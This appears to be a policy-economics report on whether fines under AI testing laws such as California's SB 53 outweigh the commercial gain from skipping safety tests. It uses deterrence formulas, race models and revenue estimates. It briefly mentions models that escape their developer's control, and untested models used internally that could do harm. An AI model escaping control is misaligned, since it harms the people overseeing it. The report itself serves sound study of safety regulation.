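# Expected penalties and race incentives under frontier AI testing laws

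## How a company weighs a fine against a head start

Frontier AI testing laws require developers of the most capable AI models to check them for serious dangers and disclose how they handle those dangers. The three most important at the end of 2026 are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. They require much the same things. A developer must publish a safety plan, assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe (for example, by helping someone build a biological weapon), and report serious incidents. In the EU it must also give official evaluators access to the model. The two American laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. All three laws impose fines for violations, up to $1 million per violation in California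 and up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales in the EU.

A developer that spends six weeks testing a model gives a rival six weeks to release a comparable one first. This creates pressure to skip or shorten safety work, called the race incentive, which a fine has to outweigh. Economists first worked out how to calculate the required fine for ordinary crime, and people often get the calculation wrong when they apply it to AI companies.

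### The deterrence condition

Suppose that a regulator can fine a company an amount F for a violation, and that p is the probability that the regulator detects the violation, proves it and makes the company pay. The expected penalty is p × F. Let G be the gain from non-compliance, meaning whatever the company earns or saves by breaking that particular duty. A company that cares only about profit complies when

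p × F > G.

If the same conduct counts as n violations, each with its own fine, the condition becomes

p × n × F > G.

If a company faces a $1 million fine and has a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected penalty is $250,000. Twenty such violations bring it to $5 million. A dispute over how to count violations can therefore matter as much as the size of the fine. (These figures, like others below without a source, are illustrative.)

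Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, argued that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With p for the probability of punishment, Y for the income from the offence, f for the punishment in money terms and U for utility, that expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). For someone indifferent to risk, it simplifies to Y − p × f, so doubling the fine and halving its probability leaves deterrence unchanged. Because inspectors and courts cost money and a bigger fine costs the state almost nothing, Becker concluded that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders is a very high fine with a very low probability. He also noted a practical obstacle to this policy, since judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. He reported that real offenders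 seemed to respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity, which in his framework means that they like risk.

*The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) surveys the theory that grew from this essay, and their dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of* (2008) summarises it. The theory's central formula sets the fine at h/p, the harm divided by the probability, so that the expected fine equals the harm. A company facing such a fine breaks the rule only when it gains more than everyone else loses. The formula is meant to allow those violations, whereas the condition above, a fine greater than G/p, stops them all. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from one skipped AI test, so G is the more usable measure here.

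Under either target, a low probability calls for a high fine, but the statutory maximum limits how high the fine can go. Solved for p, the condition is p > G / (n × F). If a company gains $3 million from a single violation and can lose at most $1 million, p would have to be greater than 3. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, hiring more inspectors cannot satisfy the condition.

When the maximum fine is far above the gain from breaking the law, deterrence depends on the regulator's ability to detect violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from Indian data law. A company saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of another billion. If there is a 15% chance that a breach occurs and the regulator detects and punishes it, noncompliance costs an average of 525 million rupees, about five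 times the saving. Compliance is cheaper whenever that probability is above about 2.9%. The paper concludes that the outcome depends on the regulator's capacity to detect violations rather than the size of the fine, but this follows only because the fine in the example is 25 times the saving.

The probability p is the chance that four steps all succeed: someone notices the violation, and the regulator takes up the case, proves it, and defends the penalty on appeal. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, all four succeed 24% of the time. Legal errors weaken deterrence further, as Polinsky and Shavell explain. Suppose a guilty company escapes with probability a, and an innocent one that comes under investigation has to pay with probability b. Breaking the rule is then profitable whenever G exceeds p × (1 − a − b) × F. Wrongful fines reduce deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals do, because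 a company that may have to pay anyway has less reason to comply. Vague duties make both errors more likely, and a duty to follow a safety plan that the company itself wrote in loose language is extremely vague. Settlements also weaken deterrence, since a company settles only when that leaves it better off than a trial would.

A company's decision ultimately depends on how likely it thinks a fine is. No fine under any of the three laws was known by early December 2026, so a developer's lawyers have no track record for estimating that likelihood.

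An incident report may give the regulator evidence of a violation. A company that stays silent faces an expected fine of p × F, so it will report a violation only if reporting costs less. With a 10% chance of discovery (p) and a $1 million fine (F), reporting must cost less than $100,000. Polinsky and Shavell show that a fine just below p × F for companies that report themselves is enough to induce reporting, and that it loses almost no deterrence. Charging a company that reports itself the full $1 million discourages others from reporting.

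### Harms larger than the company

Making developers pay for the damage their models cause would not be an adequate substitute for testing laws, for a reason Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can lose only what they have. Shavell also describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

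If an AI developer worth $100 billion has a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and that is the most it would pay to remove the danger.

Shavell found the shortfall smaller under a negligence rule, where a party that took proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for the harm regardless. Parties have more reason to take care when doing so removes their liability entirely than when it only makes harm less likely. A testing duty works similarly, since a company that skips the test owes a fine whether or not anything goes wrong, and one that runs it owes nothing. The fine can also be far smaller than a judgment for the harm. In the example, a $1 billion fine would match the expected damage, and a company worth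 $100 billion could pay it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined another remedy, which is to bar parties from an activity unless they have enough money or insurance to cover the damage. Its drawback is that it can shut small firms out of activities they should be free to pursue.

A low cap on fines creates the same problem as a company that can't pay a large fine. The company has the money, but the statute limits its loss to the cap.

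### What a company gains by skipping a duty

To deter a company from breaking a testing law, a fine has to exceed what the company would gain by avoiding the delay and paperwork of compliance. It does not have to exceed the value of the whole release, because a company that obeys the law still releases its model. Commentary on these laws often makes the wrong comparison, setting the maximum fine against the developer's revenue and concluding that the fine is trivial.

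The gain from non-compliance can be written as

G = c + D + q × V,

where c is the direct cost of performing the duty, D is the profit lost through delay, V is the value of the release, and q is the probability that performing the duty would stop the release altogether. For a page missing from a published safety plan, D and q are close to zero and c is a few days of somebody's time. Even a 1% chance of a $1 million fine, worth $10,000, may cover it. Now take three weeks of testing on a model worth $5 billion. Let the tests cost $2 million, and let each week of delay lose $10 million in profit from customers who sign with a rival for good. (Sales that merely arrive three weeks late cost the company little more than the interest.) Then G is $32 million before the last term, less than a hundredth of the value of the release.

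The last term can change this result. If there is a 2% chance that an honest test would block the release, q × V adds $100 million, far more than the other terms. A developer that already suspects its model would fail has the most to gain from skipping the test. The real gain is smaller, since releasing a dangerous model brings lawsuits and lost customers, but a company in a hurry may not count those. D can also become large if customers settle permanently on whichever model comes first. The comparison with revenue is therefore badly wrong for a duty to publish or report, but much less wrong for a test that the model might fail.

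G can also be smaller than it looks, because some testing pays for itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which firms that build products on an AI system bear costs when it misbehaves, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Audits and fines raise safety spending further in this market, but the paper assumes perfect enforcement, which means p = 1.

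### How a rival changes the calculation

The analysis so far has considered one company and its regulator. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition between several developers. In it, n teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

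Consider a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, and trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. Against that, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halve the enmity in the two-team race and the teams take every precaution.

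The original model has no regulator. This report adds one by assuming that each team expects a penalty of k × (1 − s), proportional to the safety it leaves out. The equilibrium becomes s = (μ/e) × (1/n + k), still capped at 1. In the two-team race, a k of 0.5 restores full safety. At that level, a team that neglects safety entirely expects a penalty worth half the value of success, and a team that leaves out a tenth of its precautions expects a tenth of that penalty.

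Armstrong and colleagues also found that when both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that rivals may equally discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race. Disclosure duties could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the leading developers are.

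A smaller example shows the role of the fine more clearly. Two companies are each about to release a model, and each can test it first or skip the tests. The numbers are illustrative and represent profit in any unit.

| One company's profit | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | 20 | 10 |
| It skips | 28 | 18 |

Skipping the tests raises the company's profit from 20 to 28 if the rival tests, and from 10 to 18 if the rival skips. Because skipping adds 8 either way, both companies skip and earn 18 each, although each would have earned 20 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

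If both companies face an expected penalty of 9 for skipping, then skipping yields 19 against a rival that tests and 9 against a rival that skips, while testing still yields 20 and 10. Both companies therefore test, which leaves each 2 better off than before the law, and neither pays the penalty. An expected penalty of 9 is enough even though the releases are worth 20 or more. The fine set by the law has to be larger, because a company multiplies it by the probability p of having to pay it. The fine must exceed 16 at p = 0.5 and 32 at p = 0.25, and 32 is more than the most profitable release in the table is worth.

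This result does not hold if only one company faces the penalty. Suppose the penalty of 9 applies to company A, but company B is outside the regulator's reach. B still skips testing. A would earn 18 − 9 = 9 by skipping and 10 by testing, so it tests. A's profit falls from 18 to 10, while B's rises from 18 to 28. The law makes A's model safer, but it also rewards B for being out of its reach. This gives A a strong incentive to lobby against the law or move its release elsewhere.

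Two domestic companies can also face different expected penalties. If the fine is 20 for both and the regulator catches A half the time, A's expected penalty is 10. B's work is harder to inspect, and if the regulator catches it one time in five, its expected penalty is 4, so B skips the tests.

### Whether the race really looks like this

Laboratory evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the example assumes, though with more attention to the other player. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it built up a private risk, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe play arose from early habits, the opponent's moves and the fear of falling behind, not from appetite for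 risk alone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests language models in the same type of race. An unsafe round advances a company by 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for a safe round, and pays more whatever the rival does. Its only drawback is a risk that accumulates over the race and can wipe out all of the company's winnings. These small-stakes games support the claim that rivalry changes choices, but they cannot show how large a fine a real developer would disregard.

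Some critics deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, given its risks and given that it provokes the opponent to race too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that either view can be right, depending on the level of risk. In their model, two firms advance a technology whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While that risk is low relative to the profit from further progress, each firm continues whatever the other does. Once it is high, each would stop if and only if its rival stopped. They cite an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

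In the high-danger case, the 28 in the table becomes, say, 19. A company then prefers to test if its rival tests (20 against 19) and to skip if its rival skips (18 against 10), so each needs confidence that the other will test. An expected penalty above 8 on both would still make each company test whatever its rival does, but reliable information about what the rival is doing might lead both to test without any fine. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race can continue indefinitely when firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly. Duties to publish may therefore matter more than the fines attached to them, provided the published documents show what a company has done.

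A fine for skipped tests can make a company test what it has built, but it leaves the company free to build as fast as before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models an accord that commits AI labs to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no rule about speed. The accord does not slow the race in that model, because each lab can still choose how much of its computing power goes into research. A testing fine would not restrict that choice either.

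### Companies are not calculators

Many companies obey the law because they think they should, and their staff would be ashamed to break it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that social norms help enforce the law, but they point out that the private gain from misconduct is often large enough to outweigh them. In a race, the fine also protects law-abiding developers, who need it most even though they will never pay it. In the example, a company that tests on principle earns 10 if its rival skips testing and 20 if a penalty makes the rival test too.

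People within a company face different incentives. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch date collects it this year, and the shareholders pay the fine three years later, perhaps after the manager has left. In the textbook account, owners who face the right expected fine will write contracts that make their employees careful. But Polinsky and Shavell note that an employee cannot lose more than he owns, which limits what a contract can threaten, and they see a possible case for the threat of jail. An executive who would be publicly blamed for a violation, however, may fear a small fine more than its amount warrants. The deterrence condition therefore applies to the person who makes the decision, with that person's own G and expected penalty, which may differ greatly from the company's.

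Some evidence suggests that a fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels (under $3) to parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those six centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force, and stayed near 19 in the four weeks after the centres dropped it. The four centres without a fine showed no such rise.

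Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and do not claim to know which is right. The moral explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on a teacher's kindness, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. The informational explanation is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often. It might have been something serious, such as losing their child's place, but the fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst penalty.

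None of this refutes the deterrence condition. The parents were certain to be caught, so p was 1, and in the formal version of the informational account an extra delay is worth more to the parent than the fine, so F was below G from the start. Gneezy and Rustichini grant that a large enough charge would have worked, and guilt is less likely to restrain a corporate legal department than a parent. But the informational account applies fairly well to AI companies. With no law in place, a developer that skips a test cannot be sure whether discovery would lead to a public outcry, a lawsuit or a ban. A statute with a maximum fine of $1 million may replace that uncertainty with a cost the company can budget for. That depends on the company believing that the fine is the worst that can happen, and a regulator that can also order a model off the market gives it a reason to doubt that.

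## What releasing a model first is worth

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, or about $1.9 billion a week, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Both companies have grown since. Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year on 31 October, according to the prospectus it filed for its planned share listing, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue is less certain. People familiar with the company's finances put it near $70 billion in September, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), but OpenAI later gave a figure of about $50 billion. Using the lower figure, the two companies together take in roughly $2.5 billion a week.

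These are run rates, which project recent sales over a whole year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscriptions, so one strong month raises the figure quickly. Under standard accounting rules, its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, or $1.3 billion a week, compared with the $1.56 billion a week that the October run rate implies.

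Releasing a model earlier is worth only the profit that a delay would cost the developer, which is the term D in the gain from non-compliance. If Anthropic delayed a release by two weeks, it would still earn most of the roughly $3 billion it takes in over two weeks, because its customers would keep paying for its existing models until the new one arrived.

### What happens to sales after a release

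Customers take up new models within weeks. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three releases on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Use of each new model jumped at once and then levelled off within a few weeks, except that use of Google's Gemini 2.5 kept growing at a slower pace. A new version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly replaced older versions, which brings Anthropic little extra money unless it charges more for the new one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, overtook every model it was compared with without a matching drop in their use, so it seems to have attracted new work.

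Those releases are more than a year and a half old, and switching between models on OpenRouter is unusually easy. OpenRouter's data is also probably not representative of big companies, many of which buy directly from a developer. *State of AI* (2026), a later study of 100 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on the same service, nonetheless treats its data as a representative cross-section of how people use language models.

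American consumers also switch AI providers more often around major model releases. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. Nearly all of the paying users were on plans that cost $30 a month or less. Card records leave out business accounts, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*. This is a serious gap, since about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

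The advantage in selling to businesses moved quickly between OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026, and this is the most useful evidence for that market. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the corporate-card company Ramp showing that in April, Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI for the first time. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. In the third quarter its growth fell to 47%, while OpenAI's sales to businesses more than doubled between July and late September, according to Mills.

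In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's weak quarter largely to the quality of its models compared with its rivals'. He writes that customers disliked three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. If he is right about the models, a developer gains little by being early with a model that people don't want.

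In October, Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14%. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending by Ramp's customers grew by only 1.65% that month. So either Anthropic took sales from its rivals or most of its growth came from companies that don't use Ramp. The 14% is a generous estimate of what a single release could add at Anthropic's present size, because it includes every other source of growth.

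### How long the customers stay

Egan and colleagues estimate that 20% to 45% of paying consumers are still subscribed after a year, depending on the provider, which is low for a subscription product. If customers leave at a steady rate and a fraction r remain after a year, the average stay in weeks is 52 / ln(1/r). That gives 32 weeks for the provider with the lowest retention and 65 weeks for the one with the highest. Even at 65 weeks, a customer on a $30-a-month plan brings in only about $450.

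Business customers spend far more than consumers, but the evidence is mixed on how likely they are to stay with one provider. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment. Kahn reports that its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and the company has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. These discounts suggest that customers don't find it difficult to leave.

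But customers who have the right to leave may still find it hard to do so. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that customers have built the coding tool Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that a better rival model would not dislodge it. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, has a half-life of six to 12 months, while switching costs last longer. The note gives no method for the half-life, and it was written before a share listing, which is a reason to treat its claims with caution. Still, its point about integration has some independent support. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) looked at requests for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found that older versions of Alibaba's Qwen remained in use after newer ones came out. A plausible reason is that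 customers had already tested the old version and tuned their software to it. The paper cautions that a snapshot of usage cannot show how fast customers replace models.

### An estimate for two weeks

Take a company about the size of Anthropic, with weekly revenue R of $1.5 billion. Let u be the extra sales that the new model brings, as a share of R, and let m be the profit on each extra dollar of sales. If the company releases two weeks later, it loses two weeks of those extra sales. It may also lose some customers to a rival for much longer. Let s be the share of the extra sales that it would lose in this way, and L the number of weeks for which those customers would have stayed. The gain from releasing two weeks earlier is then

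m × u × R × (2 + s × L).

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing for its customers, about 15% of its revenue. That suggests m could be as high as 0.85, and the estimate uses 0.8 to allow for other costs that rise with sales. The values of L come from the consumer retention rates, with one-third retention in the middle case. The values of u and s are judgements, although the highest u is based partly on the October growth figure.

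| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sales from the new model (u) | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Share of them lost for longer by waiting (s) | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Average stay of those customers (L) | 32 weeks | 47 weeks | 65 weeks |
| Gain from releasing two weeks earlier | $48 million | $400 million | $6.2 billion |

In the middle case, the new model adds $75 million of sales a week, of which $60 million is profit, or $120 million over two weeks. A tenth of the weekly profit, $6 million, comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival, and those customers bring in another $282 million over 47 weeks. The total, $402 million, is 13% of the company's revenue for the two weeks. It equals $201 million for each of the two weeks, well above the $10 million a week in the earlier illustration. Even the low case exceeds $10 million a week.

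The gain depends most on s. With the other assumptions at their middle values, the gain is $120 million if the company would lose no customers for longer by waiting, and $1.5 billion if it would lose half of the extra sales. Varying u across its range moves the gain from $160 million to $1.2 billion. Varying the average stay moves it only from about $310 million to $510 million.

There is no published figure for s, and it probably varies greatly between releases. If no rival is close to releasing a comparable model, customers who want the new one will wait two more weeks for it, so s is near zero and the company loses little by testing for that long. If a rival's model is due in the same two weeks, s could be large. The commercial cost of testing is therefore highest in a close race, which is also when the leader cuts corners in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

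The high case is hard to believe for customers who already have a supplier. They would have to switch within days of a release and then stay for over a year, but customers who can switch that easily can usually do it again. Customers new to AI are the exception, because they have no old system to abandon and may have built a good deal on the new one by the time a rival catches up. There have been many of them. Ehsan reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic $100,000 or more rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. A two-week lead was probably worth more, relative to revenue, while so many companies were choosing their first supplier than it will be once most have one.

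### Fast followers

The second company to release can also do well, especially if it charges less. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that cheaper models are pushing down what businesses spend on AI, and expects them to threaten revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Egan and colleagues found that consumers, too, are very sensitive to price, care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all, and increasingly treat the services as substitutes.

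Many customers also divide their work among several models, as users did in the four popular apps that *Demand for LLMs* examined. Someone who already uses two suppliers can try a late model as easily as an early one, so being first brings a trial and perhaps a few weeks of extra usage. Egan and colleagues report that consumers now do this less, as each provider's services have improved. Each switch therefore matters slightly more, since a provider that wins a customer now tends to win all of that customer's spending.

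If followers catch up this easily, s is small and the low or middle case is nearer the truth. The main counterargument is that a lead can help a developer get further ahead. It might do so through computing capacity, since more sales let a developer order more chips and data centres, which its rivals then cannot have. But two weeks make little difference to spending on the scale this requires. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The middle estimate of $400 million is less than 0.1% of the spending due by the end of 2030, and even the high estimate is only 1.4%.

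The commitments may also lead a manager at Anthropic to resist a delay that the company could easily afford. Anthropic owes much of this money however little its customers use, so a lost sale saves it almost nothing, and it warns investors that it must increase revenue quickly to pay. But if a developer's computers are already fully occupied, a new model can't add many sales until more capacity arrives, so two weeks of testing cost less than the estimate in the table.

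### Investors

A successful release can raise a company's value by far more than the profit in the table. Anthropic's proposed share price of $70 to $78 valued it at $916 billion to $1.02 trillion, so a 1% change is around $10 billion. But a share price reflects expected future profits, so adding the whole rise to the estimate would count profit from the same customers twice.

The exception is a company that is about to sell shares, because a higher share price then brings in more cash from new investors. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares, so each extra dollar per share would raise another $825 million, about twice the middle estimate of what a two-week head start is worth. This gives a developer a strong reason to release its model before the share price is set, although that reason disappears once the sale is over.

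The available evidence suggests that investors respond to the relative quality of companies' models, but over periods longer than a fortnight. When Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth became known, its estimated value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the drop was small only because everyone already knew that its models had been through a difficult period. A 4% drop on a $1 trillion valuation is still $40 billion, but it followed a whole quarter's results. Investors also don't have to pick a single winner. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that most institutions would spread their money across the large AI companies, though momentum would matter "at the margins".

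Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, by Mowshowitz's count, so a late release would not threaten its survival. It might threaten the survival of a small developer that needs a new round of funding within months, and such a developer could also gain much more from being first, relative to its size.

### Using a model before releasing it

A developer can use a finished model in its own research before releasing it to customers. Anthropic has good reason to value this, since Kahn reports that it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, four times what it spent on serving customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A prospectus has to list risks and attract investors, so the warning is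 weak evidence about how fast such research will go, but it is better evidence of what management wants the models for.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of this gain. Suppose that a new model makes research faster by a fraction g, and that the developer starts using it internally two weeks sooner. In those two weeks, it completes 2g weeks' worth of additional work, measured at the old speed. Since it now works at 1 + g times that speed, the next model arrives

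2g / (1 + g) weeks

earlier. If the model speeds up research by 25%, the saving is 0.4 weeks, or about three days. If it doubles the speed of research, the saving is one week. At the middle estimate of $200 million for each week of head start, those savings are worth $80 million and $200 million.

On these numbers, the gain from internal use is smaller than the gain from public release, but unlike the gain from sales to impatient customers, it can build up. A developer that skips two weeks of testing before internal use saves that time again with every new model. As research gets faster, a lead of a few days also covers more progress. If AI soon does most of the research, s and L will matter less than which company's models are improving faster, and the table will be a poor guide to what a head start is worth.

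The timing of a safety duty determines which of these gains it puts at risk. If the developer must finish its tests only before public release, it can use the model in its own research while the tests run, so it loses sales but almost no research. If it had to test before any internal use, it would lose both, as Anthropic does through its own decision in November to delay training its next model. A rule that covers only public release is therefore less burdensome, but it lets the developer use an untested model internally, where a dangerous one could already do harm.

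## California's SB 53 and its $1 million limit per violation

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Most of its duties require developers to put information in writing and be truthful about it. The main disclosure is due only when customers get access to a new model, so a developer can use the model in its own research before publishing anything about it.

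### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

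A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it handles these risks. Whenever it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

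SB 53 does not require a model to pass a test. A company's framework must cover how it sets danger thresholds and checks models against them, but the company chooses the thresholds, the tests and what happens if a model fails. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the law's requirements for describing testing are also less detailed than those in the bill that came before it.

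### The penalty clause

The fine comes from a single short section, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* reproduces in full. A large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it

- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the law,
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement,
- fails to report an incident, or
- fails to comply with its own framework.

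The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, and a court decides whether to impose it.

SB 53's penalty section does not penalize causing harm. If a model contributes to a disaster, its developer owes nothing under this section if it published its documents, followed its framework, reported the incident and made no prohibited statements. Because the fine is for violating those requirements, the San Francisco Public Press's figure of $20,000 per life, which divides $1 million by 50 victims, is not what a developer would owe for a catastrophe. Victims would have to sue under ordinary law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

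The section does not authorize the Attorney General to order a model off the market, and it applies only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but they face no fine under this section for violating these requirements.

### How the limit came to be $1 million

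California's *SB 1047*, which the Legislature passed but Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have allowed much larger fines. A first violation could have led to a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and court orders. But the percentage-based fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its risk assessment without causing such harm or threat would not have owed them.

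Newsom said he objected to the bill's scope because it regulated models by their size and cost without regard to how people used them. In the same veto message, he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left the amount of the fine blank in early versions of SB 53. In July 2025 he agreed to a scale of penalties, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Amendments on 5 September replaced the scale with a single limit.

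| Type of violation | Limit in July 2025 | Limit in the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $10,000 (nothing for a first violation fixed within 30 days) | $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

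The amendment lowered the limit from $10 million to $1 million only for repeat violations that were knowing and dangerous, although press coverage described the change simply as a cut. The limit stayed at $1 million for a first violation of that kind and rose for everything less serious, by a factor of 100 for an honest oversight. A court that scales the fine to severity will probably impose far less than $1 million for a late document. Still, the amendment removed the higher limit for repeat offenders, who are the companies most likely to have decided that the fine is worth paying.

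Nobody has publicly explained why the figure is $1 million. In its September analysis of the amended bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the reduction among changes made to address opponents' concerns, and called the result much more lenient than SB 1047. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told legislators that the last amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others, according to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff for the reasons, they said they were unable to answer.

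The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still thought $1 million was too high a fine for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They had a point about the correction period, since the July version of the bill gave companies 30 days to fix a first minor violation and the final version gives them none.

### What $1 million can deter

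For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the threshold for counting as large, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $1 million every five minutes at their July 2026 run rate, and every four minutes on the later figures.

The fine is adequate for most of SB 53's paperwork duties when compared with what a company would gain by breaking them, since a transparency report costs little to publish once the company has done the assessments.

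The fine is far too small to offset the cost of delaying a release for a safety test. Even if a company of Anthropic's size were certain to pay the full $1 million, that would equal the cost of only about seven hours of delay at the low estimate of $48 million for two weeks, and less than an hour at the middle estimate of $402 million.

The fixed maximum fine deters smaller developers more, because they gain less from a head start in absolute terms. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the same formula values a two-week head start at about $300,000 in the low case and $2.6 million in the middle case. In the low case, the maximum fine would deter that developer if the chance of paying it were above about 31%.

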